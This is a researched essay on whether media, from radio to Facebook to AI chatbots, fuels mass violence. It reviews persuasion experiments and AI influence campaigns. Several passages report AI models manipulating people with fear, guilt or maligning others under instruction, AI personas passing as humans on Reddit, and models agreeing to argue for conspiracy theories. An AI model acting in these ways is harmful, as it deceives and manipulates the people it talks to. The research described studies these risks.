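Weidmann's *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (2016) compared news-based records with military ones and found that better reporting accounted for part of the apparent effect of phones on violence. He also proposed a test that needs no military records, which is to check whether the effect persists when researchers count only deadlier events. Reporters will probably hear about a massacre of fifty people with or without a phone network, so reporting bias should matter less for such events. If phones really cause violence,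 the effect should not disappear. In the African data, the effect shrank as events became deadlier, and Weidmann concluded that reporting bias may explain much of the effect.

Pierskalla and Hollenbach anticipated the objection. They found that the effect of coverage was weaker far from the capital, where phones should make the most difference to reporting. They also noted that their data source had mapped Sierra Leone's civil war well without local phone coverage. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains why the effect would shrink for deadlier events. Using monthly data doesn't solve the problem either, because a new phone mast can improve reporting as soon as it starts working.

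Whether phones increase violence is still uncertain. The abstract of *Did 3G Make Afghan Insurgents Fight More Effectively?* (2025) describes the conclusions of research on phone networks and civil conflict as mixed.

### Why radio might calm and phones inflame

In *Explosive connections?* (2015), Warren used surveys of 286,299 households in 24 African states to map radio and phone ownership, and compared the maps with the locations of deadly violence. Within the same country, violence was more common where more households had phones and less common where more had radios. Reporting bias is a poor explanation for the lower violence in areas with more radios.

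Warren argues that radio favours governments that promote unity, because a broadcaster reaches everyone at once and a message that appeals to the whole nation gains more listeners than one for a single group. Phone calls are private and mostly connect people who already resemble each other, so someone who wants to turn one group against another can address that group without anyone else hearing. Warren expected phones to do the most harm where people had never had much exposure to national radio.

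The results fit this expectation. In the model that includes both technologies, the change in the logarithm of expected violence as phone ownership rises from zero is approximately

(6.716 − 6.973 × R) × P

where R is the share of households with a radio and P the share with a phone. If 20 percent of households have radios, a rise of 10 percentage points in phone ownership goes with about 70 percent more violent events. If 80 percent have radios, it goes with about 12 percent more.

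Rwanda shows that radio promotes unity only if the people who control it want unity or need the minority's support, a condition missing from the theory. RTLM was a mass medium, but about nine tenths of its potential audience were Hutu, so it could attack the minority and still address nearly the whole country. Warren acknowledges that RTLM increased violence and treats radio's calming effect as an average. Warren's data include Rwanda only after 2005, when its government was broadcasting the opposite message to RTLM's.

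Warren also measured radio ownership rather than reception, which creates a problem that signal maps avoid. Peaceful areas may have more radios because families there have not fled or had their belongings looted. Warren checked for this only in Uganda, and found no sign that violence between 2006 and 2011 had changed ownership of either device. But the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect.

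Other research suggests that phones can weaken governments without any appeal to ethnic hatred. According to *The political consequences of Africa's mobile revolution*, rural people with phones hear from relatives in the cities how hard life is there, so they trust the government less. *Liberation technology* finds that phones made people in Africa respond more strongly to economic conditions and to their neighbours' participation when deciding whether to protest. The researchers interpret the first effect as the result of information and the second as the result of coordination. A private phone call can help people coordinate because it creates common knowledge between the two callers, though a broadcast can create it across a whole town.

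### Facebook and attacks on refugees

Around a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016, and the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) opposed their admission. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. Two thirds of the incidents involved damage to refugee housing, and the rest included assaults and arson.

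They counted how many people in each municipality had been active on the AfD's Facebook page, and how many posts on the page mentioned refugees each week. Their equation is

attacks per refugee = β × AfD users per inhabitant × refugee posts + controls + municipality effect + week effect + error

With these fixed effects, β shows whether attacks rose more in places with many AfD users during weeks with many posts.

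Phones and social media did repeat the pattern. Müller and Schwarz illustrate the size of the effect with Bochum and Hannover, which differ by about one standard deviation in AfD Facebook users per inhabitant. Between a quiet week and a heated one, the estimated gap between two such cities widened by 0.013 attacks per 10,000 refugees, or about 35 percent of the average weekly rate.

This could happen without Facebook, because people in towns with many AfD supporters might react more angrily to bad news wherever they heard it. The economics blog Marginal Revolution raised this objection to an earlier draft in *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018). It also questioned the draft's measure of general Facebook use, the number of people active on Nutella's German page. Schwarz told Euronews (2018) that the measure was meant only to give a sense of ordinary Facebook use. The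 2019 draft uses it as a secondary check. It also reports that attacks did not rise more in places with many AfD voters after accounting for the number of AfD Facebook users.

Müller and Schwarz answer the objection mainly with evidence from internet outages. If Facebook helps turn anger into attacks, cutting people off should weaken the link between the two. They identified 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe outage in a given week. In those weeks, local activity on the AfD page fell, and attacks were 70 percent lower than average. Attacks also no longer rose with the number of refugee posts.

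The 70 percent figure depends on very few attacks. An average municipality had 0.007 attacks a week, so about two would be expected in 313 municipality-weeks, and one more or one fewer would greatly change the result. Müller and Schwarz also assigned 313 outages at random 500 times. Only about 3 percent of these random sets showed as clear a weakening of the link between Facebook and attacks as the real outages did. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain. They found a similar pattern during eight nationwide Facebook outages, which did not affect other websites. But each outage hit the whole country at once, so there are few separate weeks to compare.

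Even a perfect outage study could not show whether Facebook's ranking software was to blame, because an outage also cuts people off from posts, private messages and groups.

Müller and Schwarz also studied Twitter and anti-Muslim hate crime in the United States. Akhtar, Hoang-Le and colleagues confirmed the main findings in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*. An increase of one standard deviation in Twitter use was associated with 32 percent more hate crimes. The replication makes errors in the original analysis less likely, but it doesn't show that Twitter caused the crimes.

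### From a protest to another town

Research on street protests gives a better idea of how hostility spreads through a network. In *Right-Wing Protest and Hate Crimes* (2026), Sardoschau and Casanueva-Artís studied 475 Monday protests by PEGIDA, a German anti-Islam movement, and its partners. Organisers announced the protests in advance, so they could not choose the date to suit the weather. Good weather brought larger crowds and more attention in newspapers and on Twitter. It also raised the probability of a hate crime in the following days by 8.6 percentage points.

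Most of the additional offenders acted alone, and the police already knew them as extremists. Few of the crimes took place at the protests themselves. This looks more like already hostile individuals becoming readier to act than a crowd coordinating an attack.

The protests also increased hate crimes in towns that had no protest themselves but where Twitter users had previously retweeted posts about PEGIDA from a town that did. Neither general Twitter connections to the protest town nor being near it made a clear difference. This comparison separates the effect of a network of sympathisers from that of social media use in general.

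Newspapers spread the effect too. A one-standard-deviation increase in local exposure to articles about PEGIDA protests raised the probability of a hate crime by 0.04 percentage points, while the same increase for articles about counter-protests lowered it by 0.02 points. Tweets welcoming refugees had no detectable effect. Sardoschau and Casanueva-Artís suggest that potential offenders may never have seen them. If so, a rival message may reach a hostile audience more easily through a newspaper than through a network where people choose whom to follow.

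A study of Russia by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and co-authors found more evidence of coordination. The social network VK first spread among students at the founder's university in St Petersburg, so cities that happened to have more students there at the time adopted it sooner. Greater use of VK led to more ethnic hate crime only in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong. The effect was larger for crimes with several perpetrators, which suggests that the network helped people find accomplices. Nazi radio was also more effective where prejudice was already strong, but it backfired in tolerant places, and the Russian study found no comparable backfire.

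### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh, and United Nations investigators called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate. Soldiers did most of the killing, with help from other security forces and some local civilians.

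Fortune (2018) wrote that Facebook had been "implicated" in ethnic violence in Myanmar. That could mean that people used it to spread hatred, that its software promoted the hatred, or that the posts caused killings.

The evidence for the first claim is strong. In 2018 the UN fact-finding mission reported that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hate in Myanmar, where for most users it was the internet, and criticised the company's response as slow. Facebook removed the army chief's account that August. In November it published an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR and accepted that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence.

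Amnesty International made the second claim in 2022. Drawing partly on Facebook's internal documents, it argued that the company's ranking software had promoted anti-Rohingya posts because they kept users engaged. This is plausible, but a ranking system's general behavior does not show how many more people in Myanmar saw a particular post because of it.

The third claim has no estimate like the one for RTLM. The UN mission itself called for an independent investigation of how far Facebook posts had led to violence. Comparing villages with and without internet access would probably reveal little, because army units moved from village to village under orders. Propaganda may have mattered more by making the campaign acceptable to the wider public, or by encouraging the civilians who joined in, but both effects would be hard to measure.

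### A lawsuit over Ethiopia

The link can be more direct for individual deaths, as it was when attackers in Kigali killed people RTLM had just named. In November 2021, during Ethiopia's civil war, gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, outside his home. Facebook posts had named him and made accusations against him in the preceding weeks. His son says he reported the posts to Facebook and that the company failed to remove them in time. He and others sued Meta, Facebook's owner, in Kenya in 2022, arguing that its ranking software had promoted such content. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled only that it had jurisdiction, so the plaintiffs still had to prove that the posts, or Facebook's ranking of them, had contributed to the killing.

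## What do experiments on AI persuasion measure, and what do they miss?

Experiments on AI persuasion measure how much a short conversation changes a person's opinions or their willingness to do something small, such as sign a petition. Researchers randomly assign who talks to the AI, so they can be surer of cause and effect than researchers who rely on maps of old radio signals. But participants talk to the AI alone and risk nothing by ignoring it. The studies of RTLM and Nazi radio, by contrast, measured what whole villages and towns did, including what people did because of one another.

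### One participant and one chatbot

In the usual experiment, a participant rates agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discusses it with a chatbot that researchers have told to argue for one side, and then rates it again. A control group skips the discussion or chats about something nonpolitical. If the first group's average rises from 50 to 62 and the control group's from 50 to 52, the effect is 10 points.

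An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved about ten points, or that one person in ten went from 0 to 100. The difference matters because a massacre may need only a few people willing to start it.

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the initial effect remained.

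The closest thing to a broadcast in that study was a 200-word text, which moved opinion by about 7 points. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than the text. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages in the United States, so the benefit of conversation may depend on the model or the topic. Tailoring arguments to each person added less than half a point in the British study. Models persuaded best when they packed their replies with factual claims, but the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims.

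People seem harder to persuade about a presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the AI's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that remained a month later. The effect exceeded 10 points when Lin's team tested a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, which voters had probably thought about less than they had about Trump.

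In the most recent large experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 6,923 people to talk with AI models, champion debaters, professional canvassers or ordinary members of the public. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. Its advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching.

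The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. In the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. One conversation can therefore still have a small effect months later.

### From opinions to actions

Until recently, nearly all experiments on AI persuasion measured only opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

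The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Telling the AI to argue from facts about the issue worked best on opinions but worst on signing, where it added 16.2 points. An AI that could combine several techniques, such as emotional appeals and helping people plan when to act, added 23.7. Across the 15 versions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few versions, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation, so it is too early to conclude that opinions and actions are unrelated.

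Another pattern, more important for mass violence, is that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing increased mainly among those who already did. *The Birth of a Nation* and Nazi radio also seem to have had the most effect where people were already hostile. A test that measures only opinions would miss an AI that changed no minds but got extremists to act.

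In the 2026 contest with human persuaders, participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 and could no longer detect either effect.

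AI developers run such tests too. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with the model, while a control group read cards that favoured one side. Both groups could then sign a petition, ask for advice or commit part of their bonus. The petitions, investment funds and supplements were fictitious, which participants learned afterwards.

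Some participants talked with a version of the model instructed to manipulate them, for example by appealing to fear or guilt or by maligning other people. Others talked with a version with the same goal but no such instructions. In the policy conversations, the first version used manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of its replies and the second in 8.8 percent. Both versions persuaded people better than the cards did on most measures, but the first did no better than the second.

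People were less likely to adopt the view the model argued for when it appealed to fear, and more likely to when it maligned others. These are only correlations, and they don't show that RTLM's insults mattered more than its warnings. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. A frightening claim about public policy is also not much like a warning about a rebel army that really is advancing.

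The results for India differed from those for the UK and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. If effects differ that often between countries at peace, British results are a poor guide to effects in a country at war.

The outcomes in these experiments overlap little with those in the historical research:

| Source of influence | What researchers counted | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| RTLM | People accused of violence, children who had died | Villages |
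| Nazi-controlled radio | Votes, party members, deportations, letters to *Der Stürmer* | Towns |
| Serbian radio in Croatia | Votes, hostile graffiti | Villages |
| *The Birth of a Nation* | Klan chapters, lynchings, riots | Counties |
| *New Dawn* in Rwanda | Beliefs, social norms, objections in a meeting | Listening groups |
| AI conversations | Opinions, petitions, small donations | Individuals |

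The difference in the last column is as important as the difference in harm. A Rwandan who never heard RTLM still counts towards its estimated effect if a neighbour who did hear it recruited him. If a participant in an AI experiment persuades his family by repeating the chatbot's arguments, the researchers record only the change in his own opinion.

### What participants do not face

RTLM's listeners had reason to think they were hearing what the authorities wanted, whereas a chatbot in a survey has no power over anyone. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot introduce itself to some people as a human and to others as an AI, and found no clear difference in how persuasive it was. Introducing itself as an AI may therefore not make a chatbot much less persuasive, but neither version claimed to speak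 for a government that could punish or reward the listener.

Participants also have no common knowledge, because they do not know who else has had the same conversation or what those people made of it. The same was true of people who heard the private CDs in Arias's Mexican study, which had no detectable effect. A chatbot evidently can change people's opinions in private, but its effect on what they expect from their neighbours could be much smaller or larger.

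Nobody pressures participants in AI persuasion experiments to act, and someone who declines to sign a petition simply continues with the survey. In Rwanda, men came to the door to collect recruits, and refusing could be fatal. No ethical experiment could reproduce the militias or the war, so experiments can't show how a message affects someone who is afraid of both sides.

Most of the experiments also test a single conversation, whereas RTLM broadcast for a year. Repetition might keep an effect from fading, or it might put people off. In a study described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. Support for action rose among those who were well disposed towards scientific authority and fell among those who were not. Nazi radio also had opposite effects in different towns, depending on people's existing attitudes, although reading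 about the climate for a study is very different from living under a dictatorship.

Finally, survey participants have agreed to pay attention. Radio listeners could switch off, but many Croats put up with Serbian news for the sake of the music, and many Rwandans liked RTLM's lively style. A chatbot that argues politics would need a similar appeal to hold the attention of people who aren't being paid.

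### How many people could a campaign persuade?

Chen and colleagues tried to find out how many people would talk to a political chatbot by choice. They first measured its effect in a survey, where it raised support for giving undocumented immigrants cheaper college tuition by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points of that increase remained after five weeks. A three-minute video of a teacher was just as effective.

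They then advertised the chatbot on Meta, offering $1 to anyone who would chat with it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two statements to the chatbot, or 0.9 percent. If a campaign showed the advertisement to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, the number it would persuade is

reach × uptake × immediate effect × share that lasts

130,000,000 × (73 ÷ 8,253) × 0.13 × (5 ÷ 13) ≈ 57,000

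Only the last two terms come from the persuasion experiment. The reach is an assumption, and the uptake comes from one small advertising campaign. The result is the number of people who would change their view of one policy, though Chen and colleagues call it votes. Some of those people would still vote the same way.

The total depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 14 percent of the immediate effect lasted, as in the 2026 follow-up after five to ten months, the total would fall to about 21,000. If 20 percent of people talked to the chatbot, perhaps because it was part of a service they already used, the total would rise to 1.3 million. No plausible improvement in the chatbot's arguments could increase the total that much. Ben Tappin, who worked on several of these experiments, argues more generally in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that popular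 content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while a very persuasive message is rarely even tens of times more persuasive than an average one.

Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 for each person it persuades, compared with $100 for video advertisements. The comparison favours the chatbot because they assumed that it would keep its full effect in real life, while videos would keep only 1 percent of the effect measured in a survey. That was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked. At the median answer, 14 percent, videos would cost only about $7 for each person persuaded.

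Adjusting for how long persuasion lasts may be misleading when the outcome is violence. Opinions have to last until election day to affect a vote, but people can join a mob after being persuaded for only an afternoon, and most of the victims in Rwanda died within a month. The number persuaded immediately, about 150,000 in this example, might matter more than the 57,000 who still agreed five weeks later.

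The larger problem is that the calculation treats every person separately. Suppose that each person the chatbot persuades goes on to persuade *m* others on average, and that each of those does the same. As long as *m* is below 1, the total is

57,000 × (1 + *m* + *m*² + …) = 57,000 ÷ (1 − *m*)

The total doubles to 114,000 if *m* is 0.5 and reaches 570,000 if *m* is 0.9. If *m* is 1 or above, the total keeps growing until nobody is left to persuade. The campaign might also provoke its opponents into arguing back, which would reduce the total. The experiments described here provide no estimate of *m*, because their participants were strangers who answered separately.

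The total also leaves out where these people live. If 57,000 people were spread evenly among 130 million, there would be about two in a place the size of an average Rwandan village. In Granovetter's threshold model, two people could start a riot or achieve nothing, depending on who else was there. If the same 57,000 all lived in a hundred small towns, each town would have 570 of them on average.

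### Too high or too low?

The experiments probably exaggerate what AI could do in an ordinary election. Participants are paid, and no one argues the other side while they talk to the chatbot. Vargiu and Nai point out that people outside an experiment hear many conflicting messages and can ignore any of them. The acts that researchers have measured, such as giving a signature or a few pence, are also easy.

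Participants might also say what they think the researchers want to hear. That is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because some of it persisted months later, when participants had much less reason to please anyone. Knowing that an AI is trying to persuade them could even make people more resistant. Participants in Lin's study knew this, according to Nature Asia (2025), but people targeted by a covert campaign would get no warning.

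Experiments on AI persuasion could understate the danger where armed groups are already looking for recruits. If RTLM had been a chatbot and researchers had tested it on people separately, they would have counted the men it persuaded to form militias but not the neighbours those men then recruited. They would also have missed anyone who joined only because he expected everyone else to join, without changing his own views.

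So the same result, say 10 points, could be too high a forecast for an election in Britain and far too low for a country on the edge of civil war. It can't simply be scaled up or down, because the effects the experiment leaves out depend on how people respond to one another, which varies from place to place.

### Experiments that could come closer

Researchers cannot test whether a chatbot can incite murder. Akbulut and colleagues say causing participants real harm would be indefensible, and they use small losses, such as part of a bonus, as a sign of larger risks. They acknowledge tests on individuals only partly address the manipulation of groups or whole societies. But researchers could study how persuasion spreads by giving the AI a harmless or useful goal.

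One way to measure whether persuasion spreads from person to person is to randomise groups instead of individuals. Suppose 200 existing chat groups of 20 members each agree to take part in a study. In half of them, an AI talks privately to five members about volunteering at a food bank. If the other 15 members then volunteer more often than people in the untreated groups, the difference is a spillover. The researchers could also have the AI talk to five members in some groups and 15 in others, to see whether volunteering rises steadily or jumps, as militia violence did in Rwandan villages with very good reception.

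The same study could test the effect of common knowledge. In some groups, the AI would talk to each person privately and not mention the others. In the rest, it would have the same private conversations but truthfully tell the whole group that everyone was having them. Unlike Arias's comparison, this one would not depend on where people lived. A jump in volunteering in the groups that were told would show that AI can coordinate a group as well as persuade its members, though it would not prove that people would join a massacre.

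A cheaper improvement would be to ask about norms. A survey that asks "Do you support this?" could also ask "How many people in your town support it?" and "Would they think badly of you if you refused?" A questionnaire about personal opinions alone would have missed most of what *New Dawn* changed in Rwanda. Researchers could check respondents' guesses against their neighbours' own answers, and pay for accurate guesses to discourage careless ones.

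Simulations harm no one, so researchers can use them to test messages that they could not show to real people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested whether AI models could change the opinion of another model playing a voter. Nearly all of them succeeded more than half the time. But the same model played the voter throughout, and there is little reason to think it changes its opinion as often as a person would. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with simulated participants, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently. A simulation with thousands of artificial villagers could show how a cascade might unfold, but the result would depend on the thresholds the programmer gave them.

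Natural experiments would most closely resemble the radio studies. An AI service might fail for a few days, or reach speakers of one language months before their neighbours, and researchers could compare the affected places with others. Müller and Schwarz did this with Facebook, but they had very few attacks to study. A study of AI would have the same problem unless it covered many years or counted something more common than violence, such as threats. An outage would also cut people off from everything else they used the AI for, so researchers would need the company's records to know whether anyone had been talking to it about politics.

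## Does AI recreate the conditions that made broadcasts deadly?

AI makes propaganda cheaper and can make it look more popular than it is. AI does not supply the militias or the protection from punishment that helped make RTLM dangerous, but a government that already had both could use it much as Rwanda's government used radio. Nobody appears to have traced a mass killing to AI propaganda so far.

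| Condition | Rwanda in 1994 | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| A message people know they share | Radio reached many people at once | Weaker in private chats, but fake accounts could imitate it |
| An authority that can reward and punish | The new government backed RTLM | Unchanged, though governments gain another way to tell people what they want |
| Armed groups ready to act | Militias across the country | Largely unchanged |
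| A frightened, receptive audience | A rebel army was advancing | Fake recordings and videos can add to fear that a crisis has already caused |
| Weak rival sources | Few that farmers could both understand and trust | Mixed: easier translation, but new ways to plant false stories |

### Private answers

Few people get their news from AI so far. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10 percent of people use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, and 1 percent call AI their main source. Of those who use chatbots for news, 44 percent trust the news they get from them, so about 4 percent of people both use chatbots for news and trust them. By comparison, about a fifth of Rwandans could receive RTLM.

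The growth came mainly from Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette reports no increase in the UK or the United States. According to the University of Oxford, the figures come from an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The survey therefore left out people without internet access, who are common in many of the countries most at risk of mass violence.

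Chatbot answers do not create common knowledge as a broadcast can, because each user gets a different answer and cannot tell what their neighbours were told. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* warns that this personalised content could splinter public debate. Such splintering would be bad for a democracy, but it would also make a massacre harder to coordinate.

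A chatbot could tell each user that the neighbours agree. In Arias's experiment in Mexico, CDs given to people privately carried this message and had no detectable effect. A chatbot might have more effect because people can question it, but the persuasion experiments have not tested that.

### Imitating a crowd

AI could tailor messages to individuals and still make those messages seem widely shared by running many fake people at once. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Daniel Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues argue that a single operator could soon direct thousands of AI personas, each with its own history and style. These personas could join real communities and make a fringe opinion look like the majority view.

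Granovetter's threshold model shows how little fakery this might take. In his stalled crowd of 100, one person riots and two others will join only once they see a second rioter. Suppose these people follow events in a chat group, and someone adds one fake rioter whom everyone believes. The two join, and the riot grows until all 100 are taking part. Exposing the fake an hour later would not stop the riot, because it was needed only to get those two to join.

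The trick depends on people not suspecting it. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10 percent chance that most of his neighbours would support an attack. He would expect to see a flood of approving posts with a probability of 80 percent if they did and 10 percent if they did not. Seeing the flood raises his estimate to

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.47

If he thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone would fake such a flood whatever the neighbours wanted, the two probabilities become 90 and 55 percent, and his estimate rises only to 15 percent. Widespread suspicion of fake accounts would therefore protect people from this kind of manipulation, but it would also make it harder for opponents of violence to show one another how many of them there are.

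Fake people would probably be least useful in places like rural Rwanda, where attackers knew their neighbours and recruiters came to the door. They could matter more in a large city or among people scattered across a country. Researchers at the University of Zurich showed that AI accounts can pass as people in such a setting. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, their accounts posted more than a thousand comments under invented identities on a Reddit debating forum, without its members' consent. But the forum exists for people who want to hear opposing arguments, and the researchers did not test whether many fake accounts could get people to act together.

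### How far AI campaigns have spread

Most known AI influence campaigns have reached very few people. OpenAI rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A 1 means the activity stays on one platform, and a 6 means it leads to a policy response or to concrete action such as violence, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. None of the five campaigns in that 2024 report scored above 2.

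One Russian operation, Stop News, used an AI newsreader on YouTube and TikTok. OpenAI counted about 255,000 views for its 50 YouTube videos, an average of 5,100 each, and found no sign that anyone had reshared them. OpenAI had originally rated the campaign a 3, largely because of apparent partnerships with British websites, but later research showed that these were probably fictional. In June 2026, OpenAI described a China-linked campaign against American data centres, but found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

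Two campaigns in October 2026 had more impact. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* describes a fake research centre in Latin America that Russians controlled, and an Iranian network of fake journalists. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI had never before reported a campaign it considered high-impact.

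The Iranian network placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, but the articles often got few comments or reactions. The Russian group tried to damage Ukraine's reputation and intervened in local politics. One of its fake recordings had the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. Several of its claims drew fact-checks or official denials, which suggests they spread widely enough to worry the authorities.

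Both campaigns depended on people as well as AI. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that local employees, apparently unaware of who they worked for, did much of the fake centre's research themselves. The Iranian articles reached readers because real editors published them, and borrowing a real news outlet's audience is an old technique. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such campaigns for OpenAI, told KQED in 2024 that AI helps propagandists produce more content but does not solve their main problem, which is reaching people in a credible way.

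The ratings measure how far a campaign spread, not how many people believed it. Operators also have reason to exaggerate their success. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) says the Russians used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. But OpenAI can catch only people who use its own service, so a government running its own model would not appear in its reports.

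The limited reach supports researchers who think the fears are exaggerated. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that there was already more misinformation than people wanted to read, so producing more would make little difference. They also doubted that better quality or personalisation would change many minds. Later experiments have shown that conversations with AI can be more persuasive than Simon and his colleagues expected, but their point about attention still stands. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

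Their argument is about ordinary audiences, most of whom have other things to read and no militia nearby. A campaign that reached only a few thousand people could still be dangerous if those people were armed and looking for targets.

### Who stands behind the message

In May 2026, during protests against Bolivia's government, the Russian group released a fake recording of a state water company employee saying that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. Like the false warning on Radio Rwanda before the Bugesera massacres, it was a frightening message at a tense moment. But Rwandan officials used their warning to recruit attackers, while Bolivia's government denied the claim. Johnson mentions no violence afterward.

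A government can make the police ignore a murder, which a foreign operator faking an official's voice cannot do. Many governments also have some control over what AI models tell people. Since 2023, China has required AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". When the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular abroad in early 2025, it refused to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

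Private answers from an AI could be enough for one of the mechanisms behind the violence in Rwanda, the expectation that looting would go unpunished. People who know what the authorities will do can form that expectation without knowing what their neighbours have heard. If a state-run assistant told them that the law no longer protected a minority, they would have reason to believe it, just as RTLM's listeners did. No such case is known, and a government could also send this message through television or its local officials.

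Companies can change a model's answers too. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed at once, but the episode showed that a single edit can put the same political claim into many private conversations. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so a subtler change to one assistant could reach far more people than any radio station of the 1990s.

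RTLM needed presenters willing to go on air. AI reduces the number of willing people a propagandist needs, unless the model refuses. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025 tests, four leading models almost always agreed to argue for controversial positions and conspiracy theories, but agreed less often when the topic was clearly harmful. Newer GPT and Claude models did better, while Gemini did worse. Refusals offer little protection against a government that trains its own model or someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded one.

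### Fake videos in real wars

Rwandan listeners were frightened partly because a real army was approaching. AI cannot create such a threat, but it can make a war look closer or more brutal than it is. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC Verify found that the three most popular fake videos together had more than 100 million views. Many of the AI-generated clips exaggerated Iran's military strength or showed invented damage in Israel.

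That is a very large reach, but most of those views probably came from people far from the fighting. Most of the clips celebrated military success, whereas RTLM told listeners that their neighbours were about to kill them. A fake video of a village massacre shown to people in the next village would be a closer equivalent. Nobody seems to have measured whether the 2025 videos made anyone more willing to use violence.

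The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the fake Iranian journalists became more active after the United States and Iran went to war. Propagandists increase their output in wartime with or without AI, so the increase does not show that AI made the conflict worse.

AI does even less to create armed groups. It could help an existing militia write recruiting messages or find the address of someone it wants to attack. But there is no good evidence that a chatbot can replace the officials, relatives and friends who recruited Rwanda's attackers in person.

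### Rival sources

AI could have translated foreign news for Rwandan farmers who spoke only Kinyarwanda. Today, 33 percent of people who use chatbots for news say translation is one of their reasons. People in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, are especially likely to use chatbots to check whether a news source is reliable, according to the Reuters Institute.

Chatbots have not replaced other media for most of their users either. In 27 markets, 9 percent of people used them for news, and 4 percent of all respondents, or more than four in ten of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the original sources. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that 54 percent of people get news from social media and video networks, 52 percent from television and 51 percent from news websites and apps.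 But only 37 percent trust most news most of the time, so people who hear a false story may not believe a competing outlet that corrects it.

The greater risk is that the assistants themselves repeat propaganda. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes a fake American think tank that a marketing firm created while working for the Israeli government. The think tank published more than 100 reports in little over a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants rather than human readers.

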